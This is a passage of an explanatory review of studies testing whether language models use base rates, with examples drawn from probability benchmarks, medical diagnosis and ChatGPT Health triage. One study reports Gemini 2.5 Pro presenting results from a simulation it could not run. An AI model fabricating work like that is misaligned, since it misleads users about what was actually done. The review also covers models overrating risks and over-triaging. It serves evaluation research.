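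All five models tested on the simpler problems gave probabilities far from the correct ones when they answered without reasoning. The three that supported reasoning came close when they used it, regardless of how many results they had to combine. In a small example with four proteins, Gemma 4 31B gave the leading candidate 64% without reasoning and the correct 97% with it. Most of the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or cases where the model reached its token limit before finishing.

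A harder set of problems had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and chose a suitable method, random simulation, but could not run one. In one example it reported simulation results anyway, giving a protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. When the researchers let it write and run code, it answered 27%.

The study shows that reasoning models can do the mathematics, but it tests less well whether they use a base rate. Its published worked examples give every protein the same prior, so a model that ignored the prior would reach the same answer. In the example with four proteins, the evidence favours the leading candidate over its only serious rival by about 29 to 1. If the prior odds had been 1 to 29, the correct answer would have been 50%. Gemma would probably have got that right too, since its written working included the prior as a step.

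The more important difference from the Jason test is that a ProteinWorld prompt is clearly a probability problem. It contains means, variances and a list of priors, and asks for a distribution. A reasoning model has more room to notice that a base rate matters in the Jason test, but success on ProteinWorld doesn't show that it will. The Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models in the study are open-weight models from 2026, and the leading commercial models are stronger. Those stronger models should find a fully specified Bayesian calculation easy, but it's less certain that they recognise when an ordinary question calls for one.

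Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's estimates can contradict each other across conversations. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. For almost every combination of model and rule of probability, more than half of the scenarios produced at least a small contradiction. When the model answered the related questions in a single chat, the overall rate of contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

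The advice to ask for a probability and a recommendation in separate conversations has a drawback, because separation also makes the estimates noisier. If a tester raises the base rate from 25% to 75% and the model's estimate moves by ten points, the tester needs many repetitions of each version to know whether the base rate caused the change. Li and Rui repeated each question and reported averages.

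### Famous problems and faulty answer keys

Contamination occurs when a model's training text contains the test questions or their answers, so a good score may reflect memory. Base rate tests are especially prone to it because textbooks and websites have repeated the same few problems for decades. Li and Rui reduced the risk by writing their own descriptions of Jason, and ProteinWorld generates new names and numbers for every problem.

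Many benchmarks reuse published questions instead. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores with people's on questionnaires and games from six fields. In one base rate question, a study has 995 nurses and 5 doctors among its participants. John, chosen at random, is 34, lives in a nice house in a fancy neighbourhood, is interested in politics and invests a lot of time in his career. The question is whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. "Nurse" is a safe answer because the prior odds are 199 to 1 in its favour, so the description would have to fit doctors 199 times as often as nurses just to make the two equally likely.

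To check for contamination, Zhou and colleagues changed the names or numbers in three well-known tests, including this one, and gave both versions to eight models. Three models scored the same on both versions, including GPT-4o at 88%. Four scored six percentage points lower on the changed version, including DeepSeek-V2.5, which fell from 65% to 59%. The remaining model rose from 24% to 35%. The researchers concluded that contamination had not significantly affected the results.

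The check rules out less than that. In the question about John, the only change shown is the name, which becomes Mr. Werito. There are still 995 nurses and 5 doctors, so a model that had learned to choose the larger group whenever a question pairs lopsided numbers with a stereotype would pass both versions. The scores also move in steps of one-seventeenth, so a single question is worth about six points. A better variant would have 600 nurses and 400 doctors. "Doctor" would then be the right answer if the description fit doctors more than one and a half times as often as nurses, and a model that had memorised the majority rule would probably fail.

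The newer models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, did considerably better than people on most of the decision biases in the benchmark. One exception was causal base rate neglect, the failure to use a base rate that is causally connected to the case. Bar-Hillel's account implies that people find causal base rates the easiest to use, so the models may have had less room to beat the human scores. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the exception, so it is a reason to test causal base rates separately but not yet evidence of a specific weakness.

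A benchmark can also mislead by testing something other than what it is supposed to test. The Linda problem, which is often discussed alongside base rate neglect, describes an outspoken woman with a strong interest in social justice. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Recognizing it doesn't require a base rate, so a model could solve the Linda problem and still neglect base rates.

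Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested base rate and conjunction errors separately. They asked each model a base rate question from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper and a conjunction question from the 1983 paper that discusses Linda, 100 times each. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer to both questions every time. Claude 3 Opus always gave it for the conjunction question and never for the base rate question, so a model's result on one question can't be used in place of its result on the other.

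The perfect scores establish little because they come from a single item. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all neglected the base rate when Li and Rui gave them a stereotyped description of Jason. The models may have remembered the older question, or it may have been easier. In the engineers and lawyers design, a tester can mark a single estimate right or wrong only if the description is uninformative.

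An answer key can also contradict Bayes' rule. Talboy and Fuller described Steve, a shy and helpful man, and asked how likely he was to work in each of five professions. They gave no base rates and counted an equal probability for all five as correct. The professions are not equally common, and shyness is at least weak evidence about a person's job, so a model that reasoned properly from the size of each profession would be marked wrong. All three chatbots chose librarian, which may well be wrong anyway because there are few librarians.

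The Rationality Check! benchmark has a similar problem that bears more directly on danger. In one of its questionnaires, respondents rate how risky various activities are and how likely they would be to take part. The models rated risks as greater than people did, by a wide margin for risks to morality, health and safety, although they often said they were at least as willing as people to take risks. The scoring counts higher risk ratings as more rational, so a model that rated every activity as extremely dangerous would get full marks. The ratings are not probabilities and no base rate is given, so they can't show base rate neglect. They do suggest that a test of models on abuse or stalking should include enough harmless cases to catch a model that overestimates danger.

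## Tests in which the model must supply the base rate itself

People who describe a worrying partner or message rarely say how common the danger is, so tests that withhold the base rate are closer to real chatbot use. Wrong answers on these tests are also harder to explain. The model may not have learned the rate, may have learned it but retrieve it only when asked, or may retrieve it but give it too little weight. More careful reasoning might help a model that has learned the rate but leaves it out, but it would not help one that never learned it. A tester can separate these failures by asking for the rate alone, asking for a judgement of the case in another conversation, and then asking for both together.

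### What models know about rates

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) compared models' answers with ten US datasets on subjects such as health, income, education, drug use and crime. One question was whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The researchers either read the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next token, or asked it to choose from probability ranges such as 0–5%. A score of 100 meant the model's figures were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and 0 meant they were no better than an uninformed guess.

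When the models chose a range, the best averaged 41 on questions that mentioned one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions that combined several. The next-token method gave 22 and 17. A possible reason for the gap is that, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues, a model's word probabilities after a question reflect the choice of a good response, which generally differs from how often the event happens. If 30% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, "no" is the best single answer about any one of them, and a model that always gives it may still have learned the rate.

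GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini beat the open-weight models on a subset of the harder questions. A rule that gave every group the overall average scored 46, and neither model did clearly better. So a model may estimate fairly well how common something is among adults in general, but poorly how the rate differs for a 22-year-old woman.

The scoring is too harsh on rare outcomes for these results to show much about rare dangers. On the harder questions, a model scores 0 if it does no better than always answering 0%. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate of 10% is just as far off as 0%, so it scores 0, the same as an estimate of 90%. The answer ranges are also five points wide and are scored at their midpoints, so the nearest answers available for a rate of 1.3% were 0% and 2.5%. On 11 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 0 both with and without web access, but web access could have improved its estimates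 a good deal without raising its score.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for something closer to a usable prior, a probability distribution that shows both the model's best estimate and its confidence in it. The models gave one for each of 178 statistics, which the researchers had calculated from data on jobs, company finance and health. Many of the statistics were for unusual combinations that nobody is likely to have published, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a particular level of mercury in their blood. The researchers compared the models' distributions with estimates from a few records drawn at random from the relevant group.

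A model's prior was about as accurate as an estimate from five records. The reasoning model o4-mini beat a five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the labour statistics. Against a 30-record estimate, those figures fell to 38% and 9%. The models tended to overestimate, and their confidence only weakly predicted their accuracy.

Five records would be nearly useless for a rare danger. If 1% of people are affected, a random sample of five has a 95% chance of including none of them. With a flat prior, which Renda and colleagues used for proportions, that sample would give an estimate of one in seven, or 14%. A model could beat that by answering 10%, which would still be ten times too high. The result therefore shows that models have some background knowledge, but not that their priors for stalking or partner violence would be good enough to use.

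No published test appears to compare models' estimates of how many people experience partner violence, stalking or fraud with victim surveys. The nearest studies are about offenders. Plečko and colleagues found some of their best results on FBI arrest statistics, but those questions covered the sex and race of people arrested for each crime. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) compared FBI data with the gender of offenders in crime scenarios written by models. GPT-4o's scenarios were within 3% of the FBI figure for drug offences but more than 35% off for murder. A direct test of victimisation rates would be easy to run because the survey figures are public. It should cover lifetime and past-year rates separately, because a model could give the lifetime figure for partner violence among US women, 34%, as the past-year rate.

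### Why rare harms may look common in text

Reporting bias is the tendency of text to record unusual events more often than ordinary ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that people don't bother to state trivial knowledge they share with others, so likely events are underrepresented in text and unlikely ones overrepresented. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites Gordon and Van Durme's example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. People seem to have a similar bias. *CogBias* (2026) cites 1982 research in which they overestimated memorable hazards such as homicides and plane crashes.

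A model that takes its base rate from written accounts could greatly overestimate a danger. Suppose that 5% of relationships are abusive and that people write about an abusive relationship 20 times as often as a harmless one. If 950 harmless relationships produced 950 accounts, 50 abusive ones would produce 1,000, so 51% of the accounts would describe abuse. A model that used this figure as its prior would start about ten times too high, and would overestimate the danger even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly. The accounts could also distort the likelihood ratio, because few people write about a partner who looked at their phone once and apologised, so phone-checking may appear in text mostly alongside abuse.

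But models can learn more than the raw frequency of descriptions. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, which text often leaves unstated. Earlier studies had found that small models amplified reporting bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large models could overcome some kinds of it. This is only modestly reassuring, because an object's typical colour is a much simpler fact than the rate of a crime. Models could also learn the rates directly from the official statistics in their training text. The claim that reporting bias inflates models' priors for abuse or stalking is therefore reasonable but still a guess.

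Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that models process the text they receive very well but have no means of monitoring where it came from and correcting for a biased sample. They attribute base rate neglect and four other symptoms to this lack. Their theory sensibly separates having a skewed sample from failing to allow for it. However, a reasoning model can at least write that news reports overstate a danger, so the claim that models lack monitoring needs testing on reasoning models.

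### Recalling a rate and using it

Li and Rui tested recall and use together in the last of their three experiments, for which they withheld both the base rate and the strength of the evidence. The model read a sketch of Adam, a quiet, intelligent student who was curious about plants, enjoyed puzzles and had "a deep love for animals". It then estimated the probability that he was a graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science, in business administration or in computer science. In separate conversations, the model estimated what share of US graduate students were in each field, and how similar Adam was to a typical student there. GPT-4o's average answers, when asked about all three fields at once, were:

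| Field | Prior | Probability for Adam | Similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | 62% | 0.90 |
| Business administration | 20% | 9% | 0.26 |
| Computer science | 13% | 24% | 0.58 |

The other four models, which included Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Across all five, the probabilities for Adam had correlations of −0.84 to −0.95 with the priors and 0.87 to 0.98 with similarity.

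The negative correlation is weaker evidence of base rate neglect than it looks. Li and Rui wrote the sketch to fit the smallest field, and each correlation comes from only three fields, which the model judged singly, in pairs and all together. A rational judge would produce the same negative correlation if the sketch were strong enough evidence. But raising a prior of 4% to 62% takes a likelihood ratio of about 39, so the sketch would have to fit students of agricultural and veterinary science about 39 times as often as other students.

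Li and Rui argue that the sketch was hardly evidence at all, citing the models' own estimates. GPT-4o put the chance that the sketch described Adam at 75% if he was in the field and 74% if he was not, a ratio of about 1. That ratio is hard to accept when the sketch describes somebody with a deep love for animals. The question was also odd, and the models' answers closely followed similarity, so the models may not have been estimating likelihoods. A ratio of 5 seems more plausible and would give a posterior of about 17%. Base rate neglect remains the best explanation for the 62%, but its exact extent is unknown.

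When asked only for the prior probability of the field, GPT-4o gave 2% to 4%. Li and Rui then told it to estimate the prior and the likelihoods before applying Bayes' rule to Adam. It did the calculation step by step, but its prior varied from 10% to 30%. The sketch of Adam seems to have influenced the prior, which was supposed to be independent of it. An error of that size can decide the answer, because with a likelihood ratio of 8, a prior of 3% gives a posterior of 20%, while a prior of 20% gives 67%.

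The same thing could happen to the woman with the jealous partner. A chatbot might give a sensible annual rate of partner violence when asked directly, but a much higher one after reading her account. Some increase would be justified for her, because people who ask about danger are probably more likely than average to be in it. The prompt gave no such reason to raise the prior for Adam, whom it introduced only as a graduate student in the United States in 2021. The experiment needs repeating on current models, because the five tested all date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model.

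### The preference-training conjecture

Li and Rui's conjecture that preference training teaches models to disregard base rates starts from the formula that developers use to train a reward model, which scores answers and then guides the training of the language model:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c the answer the rater chose, y_r the answer the rater rejected, and r the score the reward model gives. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

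Each comparison contains one chosen and one rejected answer, so the formula has no term for how common either kind of answer is. Li and Rui argue that the language model inherits the reward model's focus on distinguishing features. It would then judge Adam by his resemblance to a veterinary student, without accounting for how many veterinary students there are.

This argument has two gaps. First, the formula compares pairs of answers, not pairs of students or relationships. If raters preferred answers that took the base rate into account, the same formula would reward a model for using it. Second, over many comparisons, the scores reflect how often each kind of answer wins. If one kind beats another 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when their scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Preference training could still cause base rate neglect, for instance because raters like answers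 that engage with vivid details, but the formula alone does not establish that it does.

The conjecture also still lacks a comparison of how the same models use base rates before and after preference training. Plečko and colleagues compared original models with versions trained to follow instructions, but the comparison was of how well the models knew population rates, and the training made no consistent difference.

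### Estimates that change with the question

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, made before-and-after comparisons for a different kind of error. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Their measure, called skew, is:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

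The researchers call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared, so the inconsistency arises when models must construct the probability themselves.

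The labels are misleading, however, because the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure are swapped. A positive skew means the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, or at least to one of the two. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a skew of −15, which their scale counts as pessimism.

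A supposedly optimistic model can give a more alarming answer to someone who asks whether a man is dangerous than to someone who asks whether he is harmless. For example, a model with a skew of +10 might put the chance that he is dangerous at 35% and, in another conversation, the chance that he is harmless at 75%, which implies a 25% chance that he is dangerous. The scenarios had reasonable probabilities of 20% to 80%, though, so the size of the skew may be quite different for a danger with a prior of 1%.

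In the before-and-after comparisons, the training that follows text prediction lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. This later training can evidently change a model's probabilities a great deal. But the results neither confirm nor refute Li and Rui's conjecture, because the direction of the change depended on the model family and skew is not base rate neglect. Applying the same design to Adam would test the conjecture well.

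Adding one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario also changed the estimates substantially, with an average gap between the two versions of 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Such a sentence can be real evidence (a founder's ten years of experience, for instance), so a change is not necessarily a mistake. More worrying, five models often moved their estimates in the wrong direction when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker, with reversal rates between 27% and 47%.

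Many chatbot answers contain no number, only a word such as "unlikely". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 such expressions and compared the numbers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most of the others, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The gap between models and people was about two points larger for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider that difference suggestive at best.

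A model that finds "unlikely" in a source may set its prior too high. If it uses the word the same way in its own answer, the user may understand a lower probability than the model would have given as a number. "Unlikely" could easily cover both 1% and 15%, which may fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting.

Even a numerical probability may not reflect everything that affects a model's behaviour. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so they contained information that the probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which suggests that testing their stated probabilities is a reasonable, if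 imperfect, approach.

### Using a base rate and condemning its use

A model might also avoid a base rate because using it seems unfair. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery. For each conversation, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the model's first estimate and its estimated surgery rates, then compared the result with its second estimate.

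The estimates were close to the calculated values, but the test hardly depended on the prior. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the posterior 100%, whatever the prior. A model that ignored the prior would have done just as well. The same happened in a second version with a pilot and a flight attendant, where over 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite.

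After the pilot problem, the models read about "Person X", who learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and who then said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. The median ratings were 3 to 4 for people in the original human study, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used gender base rates to estimate that the man was more likely to be the pilot.

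The charge is only partly fair. If nurses never perform surgery, as the models answered in the earlier experiment, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certainly doctors. Person X is therefore wrong by the models' own figures, which is consistent with a low mark for accuracy. But this doesn't explain why Claude gave the lowest possible mark for fairness and justness every time. The ratings suggest that these models give low ratings for applying gender statistics to individuals, even when they use such statistics themselves.

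This experiment did not test whether that disapproval changed the models' own estimates. Such a change would matter for questions about abuse, because the past-year rate of partner violence in the CDC's survey is more than twice as high for women as for men. A model that avoided gender statistics might give a man and a woman the same prior when they describe the same behaviour, while one that relied too heavily on those statistics might dismiss the man.

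## Medical diagnosis and triage studies

For many medical complaints, researchers have counted how many patients with similar symptoms turned out to have a given disease, so they can compare a model's estimate for a realistic patient with a reference value. Nobody can look up a comparable figure for the probability that someone who checks their partner's phone is abusive. Medical studies also check whether a model's advice is urgent enough, usually by comparing it with the judgement of several doctors.

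### Estimates before and after a test

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had answered an earlier survey. The survey described five short cases and asked for the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The estimate before the test, or pretest probability, is a prior. The researchers ran the same prompt 100 times because GPT-4's answers vary. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the results are still useful because they show where in the calculation an error arose.

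Each cell below gives GPT-4's median estimate, then the clinicians', in per cent. The reference value is in brackets.

| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72, 80 (25–42) | 95, 95 (46–65) | 25, 50 (10–19) |
| Breast cancer | 1, 5 (0.2–0.3) | 8, 50 (3–9) | 0.2, 5 (under 0.05) |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 3, 10 (1–4) | 69, 70 (2–11) | 5, 5 (0.4–3) |
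| Asymptomatic bacteriuria | 26, 20 (0–1) | 90, 80 (0–8) | 5, 5 (0–0.1) |
| Hypothetical test | – | 2, 95 (2) | 0, 5 (0) |

GPT-4 solved the hypothetical test, a basic exercise in statistical reasoning, almost perfectly, while the median clinician answered 95% when the correct answer was 2%. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons' answers still show some degree of base rate neglect.

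GPT-4 also did well on breast cancer, but it may have recalled textbook figures. It estimated a 1% chance of cancer before testing and 8% after a positive result, which are the prior and the answer in Eddy's mammography problem. The 8% fell within the reference range, but the 1% was at least three times too high for this patient.

The ischaemia case shows that a model can give the right base rate and still reach a posterior many times too high. GPT-4's prior of 3% was right, but a positive result took its median estimate to 69%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 70. The reference values imply a ratio of only two or three. GPT-4 must have greatly overrated the test, given its prior too little weight, or both. Its median after a negative result was 5%, higher than before the test, although a negative result on a useful test can't make a disease more likely.

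### When the question names the diagnosis

Asymptomatic bacteriuria, the presence of bacteria in the urine without symptoms of an infection, is common and usually harmless. The survey described the case as a urinary tract infection, but the patient had no symptoms of one, so the true probability of infection was close to zero. GPT-4's median estimate was 26% before the test and 90% after a positive result. Rodman and colleagues think the model probably accepted the diagnosis given in the question, which some of the clinicians recognised as wrong.

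The inflated prior accounts for most of the final error. Raising the probability from 26% to 90% requires a likelihood ratio of about 26. If GPT-4 had applied the same ratio to a prior of 1%, its estimate would have been 21%. That is still above the reference range, but it would have rated infection as unlikely.

Before the test, GPT-4 still had a lower mean error than the clinicians on this case, 26 percentage points against 32, even though the median clinician was closer to the truth. The clinicians disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 10% to 50%, and the very high estimates raised their average error. The middle half of GPT-4's estimates ran only from 20% to 30%. After a positive result, when most of GPT-4's estimates were around 90%, its mean error was 88 points against the clinicians' 62. GPT-4's estimates came from a hundred runs of one model, so their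 agreement is poor evidence that they are accurate.

A user who asks a chatbot how to deal with "my stalker" has named the danger in much the same way. The label may be correct, and the user may have good reasons for it that they didn't mention. But if the model treats the label as established and then counts the unexpected meetings as further evidence, its prior will be far too high.

### Probabilities for real patients

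*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the hospital records of 660 patients rather than the short, tidy cases found in surveys. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B.

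The researchers asked the model for a percentage, and they also asked a yes-or-no question and read the probability the model gave to each answer as its next token. Neither method separated sick patients from healthy ones. A useless method would give a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it half the time. The next-token method did so 49.9% of the time on average, and the stated percentages did so 50.9% of the time. The next-token probabilities varied only between 32.3% and 33.7%.

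A conventional classifier trained on the models' internal numbers predicted sepsis nearly as well as one trained on the original records, so those numbers did contain useful information about the patients. The models lacked a way to turn that information into a probability. The classifier learned how to do this from patients whose diagnoses it had seen. This supports the earlier point that the probability a model assigns to a word is not the probability of the event the word describes.

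Gao and colleagues also report that performance worsened for the less common conditions. Llama's stated percentages for heart failure were off by an average of 77 points, so its typical estimate must have been far above the true rate of 11%. But when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the error fell to 1 point. A model can get an error that small by giving almost every patient an estimate near 11%, which is well calibrated for the group but doesn't distinguish patients who have heart failure from those who don't. The study covered only three conditions and two older models, and its results were unstable, so it is better evidence that these methods were unreliable than that rarity caused the errors.

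### The same cases in a different setting

Doctors adjust their priors to where they work, since unusual diseases are more common at a specialist hospital than at a local clinic. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model does the same. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists, each with a patient history and a written description of the images. The model listed three diagnoses for each case, and the researchers counted its answer as correct if any of them was right.

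The model's accuracy was 64.9% when the prompt stated no setting. It rose to 70.2% when the prompt identified the cases as a quiz, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt described the model as a primary care physician seeing a patient at its clinic. In one case the patient had a glomus tumour of the breast, a rare growth. The model listed the tumour when the prompt gave no setting. With the primary care prompt, its list omitted the tumour and included breast cancer and fibroadenoma, a common benign lump.

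Both changes went in the direction Bayes' rule requires. The lower accuracy was not a failure of reasoning, because common diseases are more probable in primary care, and a good diagnostician who believed the false setting would also miss more of these unusual cases.

It is less certain that the model used priors soundly. The quiz prompt explicitly described rare diseases and rare presentations as more likely to come up, so the model may simply have followed an instruction to name rarer diseases. The word "quiz" could also have helped it recall the published answers, which may have been in its training text. The primary care prompt changed the model's assigned role as well as the setting, and a model playing a generalist might name fewer specialist diagnoses for that reason alone. The quiz prompt raised the accuracy of the model's leading diagnosis from 57.8% to 60.2%, a difference that could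 easily be due to chance.

The model also never gave a probability, so nobody can tell whether it adjusted by the right amount. A stronger test would keep the role the same, state how common two candidate diseases are in each setting, and ask for the probability of each. The experiment does suggest that context can shift a model's priors without any numbers. A chatbot may likewise treat what a user describes differently if the user mentions being on a domestic abuse charity's website.

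### Why models miss rare diseases

In recent tests, language models tended to miss rare diseases, although they might be expected to diagnose them too often if they always gave too little weight to base rates. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients with known diagnoses and asked for a ranked list of five diseases. They compared diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000 with "ultra-rare" diseases that affect fewer.

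| Model | Correct first choice, less rare | Correct first choice, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |

None of the eight small general models scored above 4.6% on the ultra-rare diseases. Larger models did much better, but reasoning helped less than it appears to in the table, because DeepSeek returned no answer for some of the harder cases. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points. The models also remained overconfident about ultra-rare diseases, so a user couldn't rely on their stated confidence as a warning.

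Results on patients' hospital notes are similar. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested models on rare diseases that were drawn from these notes and checked by four medical students. The models did far worse than earlier studies had reported.

A doctor or model can reason correctly and still miss rare diseases. Suppose a patient's findings are ten times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one, but the common disease is 100 times as frequent. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of the common disease. A doctor who always names it in such cases will be right ten times out of 11 and will miss every patient with the rare one. Nearly half of the patients in Jiang and colleagues' sample had ultra-rare diseases, a much larger share than a clinic would see, so a model with accurate real-world priors would score lower for using them.

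Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, observed this effect directly in a system that leaves the diagnosis to a separate Bayesian program. When the program started from realistic prevalences, it identified 62% of the patients with rare diseases. When it treated all diseases as equally common, it identified 77%, but its accuracy on moderately common diseases fell from 76% to 65%. Overall accuracy was 70% either way. The difference in the rare group was only two of 13 patients, but Bayes' rule predicts this trade-off.

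The same study gives weaker support to the idea that language models fail specifically on rare diseases. Without the Bayesian program, GPT-5.4 was right about 55% of common cases, 71% of moderately common ones and 54% of rare ones. The groups are also too small to establish a trend.

The other likely explanation is that models don't know enough about rare diseases. A model can't recognise a disease whose signs it never learned, however well it weighs the base rate. *Counting Clues* (Pu, 2025) cites research linking models' clinical knowledge to how often the relevant information appears in their training text. Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text and still found a gap between rarer and less rare ones, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out a lack of knowledge.

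A model that relies on how often conditions appear in text could overrate one rare condition and miss another. Suppose that of 1,000 people with a symptom, 50 have a well-known, frightening disease, 10 have an obscure one, and the rest have a harmless complaint. If people write 20 times as much about each case of the well-known disease as about each of the other cases, that disease makes up 5% of the cases but 51% of the accounts. The obscure disease makes up 1% of the cases but only 0.5% of the accounts.

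A model that took its priors from those accounts would raise too many alarms about the famous disease and too few about the obscure one. Representativeness would widen the gap, because the model would have a clear picture of a typical case of the famous disease and almost none of the obscure one. No study here tested this whole explanation, but it accounts for both kinds of error.

### The ChatGPT Health test

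Triage means sorting cases by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means recommending care that is too slow, and over-triage means recommending care that is too urgent. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 vignettes for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

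The 60 vignettes came from 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history alone and once with examination or laboratory findings added. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the patient reported a misleading opinion about the symptoms. That made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses. Three doctors set the correct answers. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and the rest had two acceptable ones.

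ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and over-triaged the patient in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%). The over-triage was mild, since most of it was advice to book an appointment and none of it sent a healthy person to the emergency department. The under-triage could have been dangerous, but the 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood), and 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses were to the asthma attack.

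In a supplementary test, the chatbot did not under-triage stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a tear in the aorta in any of 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies and fails when the urgency depends on how a condition will develop. That would fit judgement based on resemblance. However, the vignettes did not include prevalence and the chatbot gave no probability of disease, so the test can't show whether the chatbot neglected base rates.

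Some patients reported that a friend or relative had dismissed their symptoms, while others said that one had raised a false alarm. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, such remarks raised the share of responses that shifted to a different level of urgency, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Slightly more than half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that occurred with a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The remarks had no significant effect when there was only one correct answer. Some influence is reasonable, since a relative who has seen the patient may know something, but the opinion should count for little when the symptoms are clear.

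In a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a message with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when only symptoms and history were given, but in none of the 16 when normal blood tests were added. This difference is hard to defend, because normal blood tests provide almost no evidence about whether someone will attempt suicide, and their likelihood ratio should therefore be close to 1. The message came from the platform, so the fault may lie in a separate safeguard rather than in the model's own judgement.

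### Replies and retests

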